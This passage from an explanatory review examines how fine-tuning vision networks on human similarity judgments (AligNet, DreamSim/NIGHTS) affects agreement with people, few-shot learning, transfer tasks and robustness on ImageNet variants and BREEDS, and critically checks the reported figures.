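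Among the supervised ImageNet networks, larger ones gained more. When the classifier learned from ten images per class, average accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points for ViT-S, 6.3 for ViT-B and 8.3 for ViT-L. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that a larger network can more easily absorb the additional information about broad categories. But the larger networks also matched human judgments less closely at the start, so they had more room to improve. The final scores on THINGS offer some support for Muttenthaler and colleagues' explanation, because ViT-B and ViT-L ended slightly ahead of ViT-S. On Peterson and colleagues' ratings within single categories, however, ViT-S kept a lead of about 0.01 in average correlation. With only three networks, this is weak evidence for a general rule about size.

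Networks that start out stronger also tend to gain less. In few-shot tests, CLIP generally gained more than the stronger SigLIP, and the newer SigLIP2, which started even higher, gained less than SigLIP. Today's best image encoders will probably not see the large gains that an ImageNet classifier does.

### Agreement with people on THINGS

The table compares odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS for the original networks, the same networks with a linear map fitted by uncertainty distillation, and the fine-tuned students.

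| Network | Original | Linear map | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 39.3% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| ViT-B, supervised | 34.9% | 45.5% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L, supervised | 34.8% | 44.4% | 60.8% |
| DINOv1-B | 46.8% | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| DINOv2-B | 51.2% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| CapPa-B | 40.6% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| SigLIP-B | 43.2% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

The gap between the best and worst networks fell from more than 16 points before fine-tuning to about three afterwards. DINOv2-B, CapPa-B and SigLIP-B did slightly better than their teacher, which suggests that they combined its labels with useful information from their own pretraining.

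Fine-tuning the whole network helped most where the linear map had worked worst. ViT-L gained 16 points over its linear map, but SigLIP-B gained only one. The pattern was the same on Cichy and colleagues' arrangement data, where ViT-B's correlation with human similarity was 0.23 after the linear map and 0.75 after AligNet, while SigLIP-B's went from 0.74 to 0.75. The information that a linear map couldn't extract from the supervised networks' last layer was therefore either present in earlier layers or learnable during fine-tuning. For an image/text network, the linear map provides nearly all of the improvement on broad similarity with a fraction of the computation.

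### Agreement at different levels of abstraction

On the Levels dataset, which separates coarse from fine judgments, AligNet improved coarse-grained judgments most. The table shows odd-one-out accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| Network | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 40.1% → 67.1% | 51.3% → 58.9% | 92.2% → 93.8% |
| ViT-B, supervised | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
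| ViT-L, supervised | 35.5% → 68.6% | 40.8% → 59.5% | 93.7% → 94.2% |
| DINOv1-B | 52.4% → 65.7% | 62.9% → 62.9% | 90.1% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2-B | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| CapPa-B | 43.0% → 66.1% | 49.4% → 60.2% | 70.4% → 93.1% |
| SigLIP-B | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| Agreement between people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

The press release's "93.5 percent improvement" is ViT-L's relative gain on coarse-grained triplets, from 35.5% to 68.6%. All seven student models exceeded human agreement on these triplets, partly because they were scored against the majority answers.

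Fine-grained accuracy stayed below human agreement for every student, even with the same scoring advantage. Muttenthaler and colleagues were still surprised that it improved at all, because the random THINGS triplets contain little information about fine distinctions. They suggest that combining coarse structure from human judgments with the teacher's own local structure improves similarity at every level. The linear map had lowered fine-grained accuracy for five of the seven networks, whereas AligNet raised it for six and left DINOv1-B's unchanged.

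The class-boundary results mostly show weaker networks catching up, especially CapPa-B. The paper's main text reports a small improvement for ViT-L but gives its final score as 93.24%, which would be a decrease from 93.67%. The supplementary table gives 94.24%, which matches the reported improvement.

Vision-language models come closest to AligNet's scores on fine-grained triplets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3% on coarse-grained triplets, 61.3% on fine-grained triplets and 89.9% on class-boundary triplets. It outscored five of the seven AligNet students on fine-grained triplets, so the paper's statement that Gemini substantially underperforms them is true only for coarse-grained and class-boundary triplets.

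Improvement also depended on what the pictures showed. On Peterson and colleagues' ratings, AligNet clearly improved agreement for animals and automobiles, but for fruits, furniture and vegetables there was no apparent difference between the ways of adapting a network. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect this is because THINGS has more concepts related to animals and automobiles. A furniture retailer, for example, would need to test an AligNet model on furniture before assuming it judges similarity better than the original.

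### Uncertainty and response times

The students also became uncertain about more of the triplets that people were uncertain about. In the Levels experiment, participants typically took 2.0 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.1 seconds for fine-grained ones and 3.3 seconds for coarse-grained ones. Within each level, they also took longer on triplets they disagreed about more, so response time is a reasonable sign of uncertainty. It is only a rough sign, because its correlation with disagreement was just 0.33 for coarse-grained triplets and 0.44 for class-boundary ones.

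Before fine-tuning, the networks' entropy on coarse-grained triplets correlated with response time at 0.18 at most. The main text reports correlations of 0.48 to 0.51 after fine-tuning, while the supplement gives close to 0.4 for coarse-grained triplets and close to 0.5 for those at class boundaries. Both versions show a large improvement. The fine-tuned networks' entropy predicted response times better than disagreement among people did, probably because disagreement among only five people is noisy.

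This agreement is different from a classifier's calibration, which is whether it is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. A student network may be suitably uncertain about whether a canoe or a dog is the odd one out and still classify a blurred fox as a cat with far too much confidence.

### How the representations changed

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how distances between ImageNet images changed during fine-tuning. Distances tend to grow overall, so they expressed each change relative to the others, in standard deviations. In ViT-B, two images from the same narrow category, such as two golden retrievers, moved closer by about 1.7 standard deviations. A poodle and a golden retriever, which are both dogs, would typically move closer by 1.5, and an owl and a poodle, which are both animals, by 0.75. Images from different broad categories, such as an owl and a truck, moved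 apart by 0.4. These changes matched the category hierarchy, although the hierarchy was not a training target.

The changes were larger in later layers than in earlier ones, which makes sense because the objective compares only the final representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested for side effects on perceptual judgments using BAPPS, in which people compare distorted versions of a small image patch. They used the first five of each network's 12 layers. Across five networks and six kinds of distortion or image processing, no score changed by more than 1.8 percentage points, and most changed by less than half a point. Most of the changes were improvements, but DINOv1-B became significantly worse on the distortion tests. AligNet thus has little effect on how early layers represent blur, noise and similar changes.

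Fine-tuning also made networks with different kinds of pretraining much more similar to one another. All the students learned from the same teacher, so this convergence is unsurprising and doesn't show that they independently arrived at a human way of organising images. Mahner and colleagues provide more informative evidence by comparing nine AligNet models with a wider set of networks. They found that average universality, their measure of how much of a model's structure recurs in other models, rose from 0.203 to 0.258.

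### Limits, and work that builds on AligNet

Mahner and colleagues also tested whether the released models agree better with people. Average odd-one-out accuracy for the nine models rose from 48.0% to 57.9% after fine-tuning, so a second group has also found an improvement. But the gain is only half the average of about 20 points for the seven networks in the THINGS table above. This doesn't contradict the original result, since the two studies used different sets of networks and may have computed similarity differently, but it is a reason to measure the improvement again for each use.

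The aligned models were also better at predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area important for recognising objects. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity rose from 0.352 to 0.404. This is useful evidence because the fine-tuning used no brain data, but the increase is modest and does not directly measure how the models classify difficult images.

Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that AligNet ignores both context and relations more complex than the similarity of two images. Born and colleagues have since accounted for context by adding a context-dependent map to the released models. With that map, the aligned networks performed at very similar levels despite their different pretraining. AligNet also learns one average set of judgments, although judgments may differ systematically between individuals and cultures. Muttenthaler and colleagues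 point out that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable, because human judgments contain errors and contradictions.

The press release goes further than the paper in claiming that the aligned models show no loss in performance. In the one-shot tests, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. AligNet is likely to improve learning from very few examples, but improvement isn't guaranteed on any particular dataset.

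It is also unclear whether closer agreement with people makes a network easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) used Levels and two other datasets to compare agreement on similarity with three measures of how well people can interpret a model. Agreement on fine-grained similarity did not correlate significantly with any of the three. The paper concludes that organising features around broad categories matters more for interpretability than capturing fine visual detail. If so, AligNet changes the kind of structure that matters for interpretability. But the reported p-values imply a comparison of only about six models, far too few to rule out a moderate effect of fine-grained agreement. Comparing different models also can't show what fine-tuning would do to one of them.

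A network may not need human similarity judgments to acquire humanlike global structure. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that training with very broad class labels produced closer agreement with THINGS judgments than training with 1,000 classes. The coarsely trained models also beat the pretrained supervised, DINO and CLIP models in the comparison. This fits the idea that ordinary classifiers neglect broad categories because their labels don't require them. It is harder to reconcile with Muttenthaler and colleagues' explanation that Ecoset networks agree poorly with human judgments mostly because Ecoset has only 565 classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000, since the coarse-label results show that fewer classes can go with better agreement. The way classes group images may matter more than the number of classes.

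*Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) applied the odd-one-out approach to video and trained directly on human answers, without a teacher. People watched three short clips of social situations and chose the odd one out, after being told to focus on what the people in the clips were doing. A video model then learned from an objective that combines a triplet loss with RSA, so it had to fit the whole table of similarities as well as individual choices. The researchers tested it on 50 clips that appeared in no training triplet, so the test could detect the kind of overfitting that direct fine-tuning on THINGS produced. However, the noise ceiling for these clips was an R² of only 0.213, or a correlation of about 0.46, so even a model that captured everything consistent in the human answers would have a low score.

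## Training on perceptual instead of conceptual judgments

Each THINGS triplet shows three different kinds of object, so people mostly make conceptual judgments, comparing what the objects are. For other datasets, people make perceptual judgments about which of three pictures of the same kind of object look alike. If all three show foxes, people can't use the category to choose, so they have to compare pose, colour, layout or the number of animals. The division isn't strict, because people also use colour and texture when they answer THINGS triplets.

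Training on conceptual judgments can teach a network to discount details that training on perceptual judgments teaches it to keep. For example, a network has to discount colour and pose to place a sleeping red fox near a grey fox standing in snow, but it needs both to predict which of two other foxes looks more like the sleeping one. Conceptual judgments should therefore help more with recognising categories, and perceptual judgments more with counting objects or finding a particular jacket in another photograph.

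The lizard argument gives little reason to expect that training on perceptual judgments will improve robustness, because these judgments don't show which different-looking things belong together. They do cover changes in pose and viewpoint, which also make ObjectNet hard. But training on them teaches a network to register those changes, while a classifier needs to ignore them.

### The NIGHTS dataset

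The main dataset of this kind is NIGHTS, which Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) describe in *DreamSim*. They took category names from ImageNet and five other datasets and used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to make sets of three images, each set from one short prompt such as "An image of a fox". One image served as the reference, and people chose which of the other two was more similar to it.

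Fu and colleagues wanted judgments that people make instinctively and agree on, so they collected votes on 100,000 triplets in up to ten rounds and dropped a triplet as soon as two people disagreed about it. They also discarded all answers from the roughly 20% of participants who failed a check in which one option was an exact copy of the reference. The final dataset has 20,019 triplets, each with at least six unanimous votes and about seven on average. The votes cost less than $4,800, so a small team could afford a similar dataset for its own images.

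Seven unanimous votes make a fairly clean label. If people in general split evenly on a triplet, it has a 1.6% chance of receiving seven identical votes. If they split 80–20, the chance is still 21%, so the dataset retains some triplets on which people disagree. Keeping only unanimous triplets discards most of the information about uncertainty and makes scores look high because the hard cases are gone. A score of 96% on NIGHTS is not comparable with one of 62% on THINGS, where the noise ceiling is about 67% and chance is one third instead of one half.

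### How DreamSim learns from the choices

DreamSim is the similarity measure that Fu and colleagues trained on NIGHTS. For each triplet, the network computes the cosine distance from the reference to image A, d_A, and to image B, d_B. Training minimises

max(0, m − y(d_A − d_B))

Here y is 1 if people chose B and −1 if they chose A, and the margin m is 0.05. Suppose people chose B, and the distances are 0.30 for A and 0.28 for B. B is closer by only 0.02, so the loss is 0.03. If training reduces B's distance to 0.20, the gap is 0.10 and the loss is zero. The network then learns nothing more from this triplet, which limits how far any one answer can distort the representations.

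Fu and colleagues changed the network with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A W with 768 rows and 768 columns contains 589,824 numbers. At the rank they used, 16, the thin matrices are 768 × 16 and 16 × 768, and together contain 24,576 numbers. In total, the researchers trained about 0.67% of each model's parameters, which worked better than fine-tuning all of them.

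The final version joins the representations of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Before training, it matched human judgments on 90.8% of the test triplets. Training a small network on top of the frozen representations raised this to 93.4%, and LoRA raised it to 96.2%.

Training on NIGHTS improved nearly every network's agreement with people on BAPPS, the dataset of distorted image patches, but agreement on THINGS fell. Since a network can become more aligned on one kind of judgment and less aligned on another, anyone who calls a model "human-aligned" has to specify which judgments they mean. Fu and colleagues suggest that people making an automatic judgment attend to appearance more than category. The result is weak evidence for that, because the images in a NIGHTS triplet share a category, so people could only compare their appearance.

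Fu and colleagues also examined which parts of an image DreamSim uses. Replacing the background with noise changed its choices less than replacing the foreground did, which is encouraging for images with misleading backgrounds. But its choices also followed colour more closely than DINO's or OpenCLIP's did, and colour is one of the cues that can mislead a classifier when conditions change.

### Gains and losses on other tasks

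In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on NIGHTS improves networks for purposes other than judging similarity. They used LoRA to fine-tune five base-sized vision transformers (DINO, DINOv2, CLIP, OpenCLIP and SynCLR) and the three-network combination from DreamSim. SynCLR had already learned from generated images, so if it also improves, the gain is less likely to come merely from training on more of them.

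The table shows results before and after training on NIGHTS. Retrieval is the share of shoppers' photographs for which the network's first match in a catalogue was the right garment. Counting error is the average error in the number of objects in rendered scenes, so lower is better. The other columns give the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen representations.

| Network | Retrieval | Counting error | CIFAR-100 | Pets | Scenes | House numbers |
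|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 8.0% → 11.7% | 1.25 → 1.08 | 83.0% → 80.8% | 93.1% → 91.0% | 74.8% → 69.7% | 70.8% → 73.2% |
| DINOv2 | 6.0% → 9.0% | 1.18 → 0.84 | 88.9% → 87.7% | 95.9% → 89.7% | 81.9% → 77.0% | 61.2% → 63.3% |
| CLIP | 4.6% → 8.6% | 1.09 → 0.81 | 76.5% → 76.4% | 87.6% → 85.5% | 80.6% → 78.1% | 65.4% → 69.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 14.9% → 16.9% | 0.97 → 0.80 | 82.4% → 75.8% | 90.4% → 83.7% | 82.3% → 76.6% | 73.1% → 70.9% |
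| SynCLR | 4.9% → 8.4% | 1.05 → 0.98 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 92.9% → 90.5% | 81.4% → 75.7% | 56.2% → 70.9% |
| Combination | 13.5% → 23.4% | 1.10 → 0.83 | 86.8% → 85.0% | 94.4% → 91.9% | 83.9% → 82.5% | 80.1% → 82.2% |

Retrieval improved for every network. Across three datasets, 35 of 36 counting scores also improved, probably because the images in many NIGHTS triplets differ in the number of objects.

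Sundaram and colleagues tuned only DINO and DINOv2 for their tests of segmentation, which assigns a category to each pixel, and depth estimation. They applied the same loss to a longer vector that included the average of the network's vectors for small image patches, so that the human choices would also affect local features. DINO improved on all ten segmentation measures and DINOv2 on six. According to the paper's table, DINO also improved on 17 of 18 depth measures, although the text says it improved on all of them. DINOv2 improved on only ten. Some of the test datasets had been used to help choose DINOv2's original training images, so further training may have erased an advantage it had on those datasets.

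Ordinary classification mostly became worse. On six datasets of natural images (the first three classification columns above, plus textures, flowers and general objects), accuracy fell in 34 of 36 comparisons, and the average change over all 36 was a drop of 2.8 points. The exception was house numbers, on which five of the six networks improved. The earlier version of Sundaram and colleagues' abstract mentions only that performance on other tasks was widely preserved, while the published version reports the loss on natural images.

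Sundaram and colleagues suggest that training on NIGHTS hurts fine distinctions because images that look alike may belong to different categories. The loss also pushes one of two images of the same category away from the reference, which is the opposite of what a classifier needs. The drop on scenes shows that the damage isn't limited to near-identical classes.

The counting result depends on how it is measured. In the table, the network predicts the count from the most similar labelled images. When a linear classifier predicted the count instead, training lowered accuracy for five of the six networks, from 90.9% to 81.7% for SynCLR. Sundaram and colleagues object that accuracy gives no more credit for guessing four objects than for guessing ten when the answer is five. Training may also have mainly increased the effect of existing information about number on the distances between images,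 which would help nearest-neighbour methods but not a classifier that learns its own weights. This can't be the full explanation, because training also made linear classifiers 13 to 22 points better at locating a shape in simple drawings.

### Replacing NIGHTS with other judgments

To find out whether any additional triplets would have helped, Sundaram and colleagues repeated the training with the same settings, using 13,900 triplets from each of NIGHTS, BAPPS, THINGS and ImageNet. The ImageNet triplets were labelled without human similarity judgments. Each had two images from one class and one from another, and the label marked the two from the same class as the more similar pair.

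Training on NIGHTS improved counting and retrieval the most. BAPPS and ImageNet had little effect, and THINGS made the networks worse. NIGHTS also worked best of the four datasets for segmentation and depth estimation, where training on the others often made DINO worse. On selected classification datasets, the original DINO usually did best, and training on BAPPS or ImageNet often reduced performance less than training on NIGHTS.

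Training on NIGHTS improved retrieval quickly. Performance declined after about 1,000 steps but stayed above the original level. At 16 triplets per step, 1,000 steps is little more than one pass through the data. The version that best predicts human choices may not be the most useful one, so anyone repeating the method should save several early versions and compare them on the intended task.

### Quantity, noise or the kind of similarity

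The harm from training on THINGS triplets seems to conflict with AligNet's results. AligNet's labels derive from the same human answers, yet training on them improved performance on most one-shot classification tests. AligNet has ten million triplets, about 700 times as many as Sundaram and colleagues used.

The number of triplets can't explain why NIGHTS did better than THINGS, since Sundaram and colleagues used the same number of each. It also poorly explains AligNet's success, because fine-tuning directly on the much larger full set of THINGS answers failed as well. The number of images is a better candidate, since the 13,900 NIGHTS triplets contain about 41,700 images, while the THINGS triplets reuse at most 1,854. The ImageNet triplets, which also cover tens of thousands of images, did little harm to counting and retrieval. More images may therefore prevent damage, but they didn't improve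 performance by themselves.

Noise probably contributes too, because Sundaram and colleagues' loss treats each individual THINGS answer as correct, whereas AligNet trains on probabilities. However, gLocal improved few-shot classification with the same answers, so noisy answers can evidently be useful if the training method limits their effect.

The labels also differ in how much the network can learn from them. A network learns little from a label that only pairs two images of the same class if it already places those images closer together by more than the margin. AligNet's probabilities carry more information, which may be why Muttenthaler and colleagues could build its triplets from ImageNet classes and still get good results.

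The kind of similarity judgment best explains which tasks improved. NIGHTS helped with number, position and matching particular objects, while AligNet helped with classification from few examples. Sundaram and colleagues likewise suggest that conceptual judgments may be better for classification. But no experiment here changed only the kind of judgment, since NIGHTS and THINGS also differ in their images, whether those images are real, and the number of votes. A cleaner test would be to collect both kinds of judgment on the same triplets, with equal numbers of votes, and train on each with the same loss. Wang and colleagues asked people about several aspects of each triplet, and their dataset could be a starting point.

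### Which of these tests involve a distribution shift

Most of the gains and losses above concern transfer to a new task. The pet classifier, for example, learns from labelled pet photographs and is tested on others from the same collection. Neither its lower accuracy nor the better counting on rendered scenes shows that the network's robustness changed.

Sundaram and colleagues tested a tuned network on medical images and frames from a 3D game, which they describe as out-of-distribution. For each new image, the network picked three labelled examples to show a vision-language model alongside it, and the model's classification accuracy improved. The images look unlike those in NIGHTS, so the result is evidence that the network is useful in unfamiliar domains. But the labelled examples came from the same dataset as the new image, so there was no shift between them.

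Clothing retrieval comes closer to testing robustness to distribution shift, because shoppers' photographs differ systematically from shop photographs in lighting, background and pose. But no comparison test matches photographs from the same source, so the gain could reflect better matching of clothes in general, with no special benefit under shift.

Only the depth estimation experiment explicitly tests a distribution shift. Sundaram and colleagues trained a linear layer on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, and tested it on the 4D Light Field dataset. DINO's root mean square error fell from 3.817 to 3.757, or 1.6%, and its other five measures also improved. DINOv2's error rose from 3.460 to 3.720, or 7.5%, and only three of its six measures improved. The paper's claim of strong generalisation therefore fits the DINO results, though the gain was small, but not the DINOv2 results.

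Fu and colleagues also tested DreamSim on unusual images. Given a photograph, it found matching sketches more often than OpenCLIP (recall of 0.32 against 0.20 in the first ten results). Participants preferred DreamSim's search results on ImageNet-R 36.8% of the time and OpenCLIP's 28.7%. But DreamSim combined three networks in both tests and its competitors were single networks, which may account for some or all of the gain. DreamSim also beat its competitors on ObjectNet as a nearest-neighbour classifier. This would show robustness only if the labelled neighbours came from a different source and DreamSim lost less accuracy from that shift.

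More recent studies report other benefits. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that human-aligned models make it easier to identify from brain activity what a person is seeing. *Beginning with You* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used NIGHTS at the start of training instead of the end, to initialise CLIP's image encoder before training on a large collection of images with text. It reports significant improvements across 29 classification benchmarks without task-specific fine-tuning, whereas Sundaram and colleagues found losses. On ImageNet, the gains appeared only after about 15 passes through the data. Perceptual judgments may do less harm to classification when a network still has plenty of training left to learn categories. But higher accuracy across many benchmarks doesn't show that a network loses less accuracy under shift.

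Comparisons between ordinary networks give some reason to doubt that training on perceptual judgments improves robustness. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared vision transformers with human judgments of distorted images. Larger models, longer training, stronger regularisation and more data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) all reduced agreement with people. Kumar and colleagues had found a similar decline among accurate ImageNet classifiers, and they cite several studies in which networks with better ImageNet accuracy were usually more robust to corruption and distribution shift. So the ordinary networks that agree most with people about distortions may well be among the less robust. This is only a correlation across networks, and training a particular network on perceptual judgments could still improve both its agreement with people and its robustness.

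## Testing the aligned model on shifted natural images

Alignment can raise a network's accuracy on ordinary images, on shifted images or on both, so a robustness test has to measure both. Most of the experiments described so far tested learning from few examples or transfer to a new task instead. The most direct evidence comes from Muttenthaler and colleagues' tests of AligNet's student networks on several variants of ImageNet and on BREEDS.

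### Comparing a network before and after alignment

The test compares two frozen networks, the original and its aligned version. Each converts the ImageNet training images into vectors, and a linear probe learns the 1,000 classes from each set of vectors. Both probes then classify the same ordinary validation images and shifted images. Each image passes through each frozen network only once, and for a base-sized vision transformer the 1.28 million training vectors take up about 4 gigabytes, so the test needs few computing resources compared with the alignment.

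The two probes should be tuned by the same procedure, but their settings may differ. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that representations tend to grow in scale during AligNet fine-tuning. If every vector doubles in length, a probe can produce the same class scores with weights half as large, which cuts a penalty on squared weights to a quarter. The same penalty strength would therefore restrict the aligned network's probe less than the original's. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the vectors to a common average length, or by choosing each probe's penalty strength on held-out ordinary images. They shouldn't choose it on ImageNet-A or any other shifted set, because that would tune the probe to the test.

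ImageNet-A covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Scores depend on whether the probe's possible outputs include all 1,000 classes or only those 200, so both networks need to be scored the same way. The accuracy on ordinary images used for comparison should also be measured on those 200 classes.

In the *Nature* version of the AligNet paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the examples in the overview figure, calculated as p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of images. For a network that scores 15% on the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A, the interval is about 0.8 points either way. This formula treats the two networks separately, although they classify the same images. A paired comparison counts only the images that one network classifies correctly and the other doesn't. If, for example, only the aligned network is right on 600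 images and only the original is right on 300, the gain is 300 images, or 4 points, with a standard error of about (√900)/7,500, or 0.4 points. Neither method accounts for differences between fine-tuning runs, so confirming a gain of a point or less requires repeated runs.

### Effective robustness

Classifiers that do better on ordinary images usually do better on shifted ones too, as Recht and colleagues found with ImageNet-V2. Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on shifted images beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts:

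effective robustness = A_shift − β(A_ord)

A_shift and A_ord are the accuracies on shifted and ordinary images. β is a line or curve that predicts A_shift from A_ord, and researchers fit it to many networks without special robustness training.

In another invented example, β rises by 1.2 points for every point of ordinary accuracy. Alignment raises a network's ordinary accuracy from 75% to 77% and its shifted accuracy from 50% to 54%. β therefore rises by 2.4 points, and since shifted accuracy rises by 4, effective robustness rises by 1.6. If shifted accuracy had reached only 52%, it would still have improved, but effective robustness would have fallen by 0.4 points.

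Someone choosing a network for difficult photographs mainly cares about its raw accuracy on them, whatever the reason for it. But alignment makes a network more robust, and not just a better classifier, only if it increases effective robustness. The AligNet paper reports only changes in raw accuracy.

### AligNet on the ImageNet variants

AligNet raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points across all networks and test sets, which Muttenthaler and colleagues consider large for tests of this kind. The average includes ImageNet ReaL, which uses the ordinary validation images with corrected labels, so its images are not shifted. The table shows the average changes the paper reports for individual sets.

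| Test set | What differs from ordinary ImageNet | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ReaL | Corrected labels, same images | +1.5 points |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because a standard network failed on them | +5.6 points |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur and other corruptions | +1.8 points |
| ImageNet-R | Sketches, sculptures and other renditions | +1.4 points |

Without ImageNet-A, the overall average gain would be only about two points. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose for all the networks in the main comparison, by up to 9.5 points. The paper reports this figure alongside a 1.6-fold improvement for CapPa, the network that learned to write captions. If both figures describe CapPa, its accuracy rose from roughly 16% to 25%. That is a substantial gain, but the network would still misclassify about three quarters of the images, far more than people do.

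The gains on corruptions and renditions were small, and the SigLIP networks became slightly worse on both. Muttenthaler and colleagues say this fits the purpose of AligNet, which is to give networks clearer concepts, not to help with errors caused by corruption or artistic style. These results also fit the predictions of the lizard argument.

SigLIP may have declined on renditions because fine-tuning on photographs made it lose some of what it had learned about drawings. Its original training data, a huge collection of web images, probably includes many drawings, whereas AligNet's triplets come from ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. Fine-tuning the same network on AligNet triplets made from both photographs and drawings would test this.

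The evidence on whether alignment helps with misleading backgrounds comes mostly from ImageNet-A, which mixes that problem with many others. Results on ObjectNet would show this more directly, but the supplement's comparison of AligNet with other methods leaves the ObjectNet column empty for the aligned networks.

### Comparison with other training methods

For that comparison, Muttenthaler and colleagues took the results for other methods from the survey by Liu and colleagues. All the networks are base-sized vision transformers. The masked autoencoder learned by filling in hidden parts of images.

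| Training | ImageNet | ReaL | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised | 75.7 | 80.9 | 61.6 | 11.3 | 32.8 | 34.3 |
| Adversarial training | 73.4 | 80.6 | 60.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 | 36.6 |
| Masked autoencoder | 83.6 | 88.1 | 73.1 | 37.4 | 49.8 | 49.4 |
| CLIP | 68.4 | 75.1 | 61.9 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 29.3 |
| Supervised with AligNet | 77.6 | 83.6 | 65.4 | 15.2 | 40.2 | 72.3 |
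| SigLIP with AligNet | 82.8 | 87.0 | 73.3 | 37.0 | 81.4 | 74.8 |

The ImageNet-C column can't be a correct before-and-after comparison. It seems to show AligNet raising the supervised network's score by 38 points, from 34.3 to 72.3, but the same supplement gives an average gain of 1.8 points. If that average covers the seven main students, the other six must have lost more than four points on average, and the text mentions only slight losses for SigLIP.

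The survey's ordinary network, in the first row, is probably not the one that Muttenthaler and colleagues aligned, because they trained their own supervised transformers. The two sources may also have scored ImageNet-C differently. The aligned supervised network scores only 5.3 points lower on corrupted images than on ordinary ones, while the survey's ordinary network scores 41.4 points lower. Milder corruptions or a different way of averaging could produce such a gap, but the supplement doesn't explain it. It is safest to ignore the ImageNet-C comparison and use the 1.8-point average. The apparent gains of 3.9 points on ImageNet-A and 7.4 on ImageNet-R also come from comparing different networks, so they aren't reliable estimates of AligNet's effect.

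SigLIP with AligNet has the best scores in the table on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, but the table has no row for SigLIP without AligNet. According to the text, alignment slightly lowered SigLIP's accuracy on both sets, so these two results are evidence for SigLIP's pretraining, not for alignment.

The main text of the *Nature* version says that AligNet's improvements are "comparable to state-of-the-art methods designed for precisely this problem". The supplement's discussion supports a narrower claim, that AligNet performs about as well on average as adversarial training. That is a low standard for ImageNet-A, because adversarial training does worse there than ordinary training. The supervised network with AligNet scores 15.2% there, while the masked autoencoder scores 37.4% and CLIP scores 50.0%. Networks trained in either of those two ways can also be fine-tuned with AligNet, so the methods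 aren't strictly competitors.

The survey's figures also allow a rough check of effective robustness. The masked autoencoder is 7.2 points more accurate than the ordinary supervised network on ReaL and 26.1 points more accurate on ImageNet-A, a ratio of about 3.6. At that ratio, AligNet's average gain of 1.5 points on ReaL would correspond to a gain of 5.4 on ImageNet-A, and the actual gain was 5.6. For ImageNet-R, the same calculation gives 3.5 points, but the actual gain was 1.4.

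This shows that better ordinary classification could predict most of the large gain on ImageNet-A. It can't rule out an effect of AligNet on effective robustness, because two networks are far too few to fit β and the relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy is probably curved. CLIP is a clearer case of effective robustness, because it scores almost 39 points higher than the supervised network on ImageNet-A even though its ordinary accuracy is 7.3 points lower.

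### Whether stronger networks gain less

SigLIP2 benefited least from AligNet, which had a negligible or even harmful effect on its ImageNet-variant results. The older CLIP generally gained more than SigLIP, as it had in the few-shot tests. On BREEDS, too, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks with lower initial accuracy gained more.

Part of this pattern comes from measuring gains in percentage points. A network that goes from 60% to 66% accuracy loses 15% of its errors, and so does one that goes from 90% to 91.5%, but the first gain looks four times as large. Reporting the share of errors removed alongside the gain in points makes networks of different strength easier to compare. The choice of measure can't explain SigLIP2's losses, though, because a high starting accuracy only limits how much a network can gain.

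The teacher may be part of the explanation. AligNet's labels come from a SigLIP network, and a student that already represents images better than its teacher in some respects may lose accuracy by copying it. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest using the largest SigLIP2 as a new teacher. If that restored the gains for SigLIP2 students, the old teacher was probably what limited them. If it didn't, strong networks may have little left to learn from this kind of data.

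Initial accuracy doesn't fully explain the gains. On the ImageNet variants, the main students pretrained on ImageNet gained the least, although some of them were among the weakest. They had already learned from the images that AligNet uses, so part of the other networks' gain may come from extra exposure to ImageNet. Size also had an effect. Before fine-tuning, the smallest supervised transformer did best on all four versions of BREEDS and the largest did worst, but fine-tuning reversed the order. If weaker networks had only been catching up, the order should have stayed the same.

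Anyone starting with a current image encoder should therefore plan for a result like SigLIP2's rather than CapPa's, and test the original network as carefully as the aligned one.

### What the BREEDS results show

BREEDS gives the most consistent evidence in AligNet's favour. Muttenthaler and colleagues report significant improvements on all four versions for all the main types of network, with an especially large gain for the supervised ViT-B. In the supplement, they make a slightly weaker claim for SigLIP2, which improved in most cases. Even SigLIP-So400m, the network on which the teacher is based, improved when fine-tuned on AligNet. It improved less than any other network, though, and some students overtook it on Entity-30.

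A network does better on BREEDS if it groups related subtypes, and AligNet's cluster-based triplets train this grouping directly. The result therefore supports the lizard argument on the test where its prediction is clearest. It provides much less evidence about shifts in lighting, style or image quality, which leave the subtypes unchanged.

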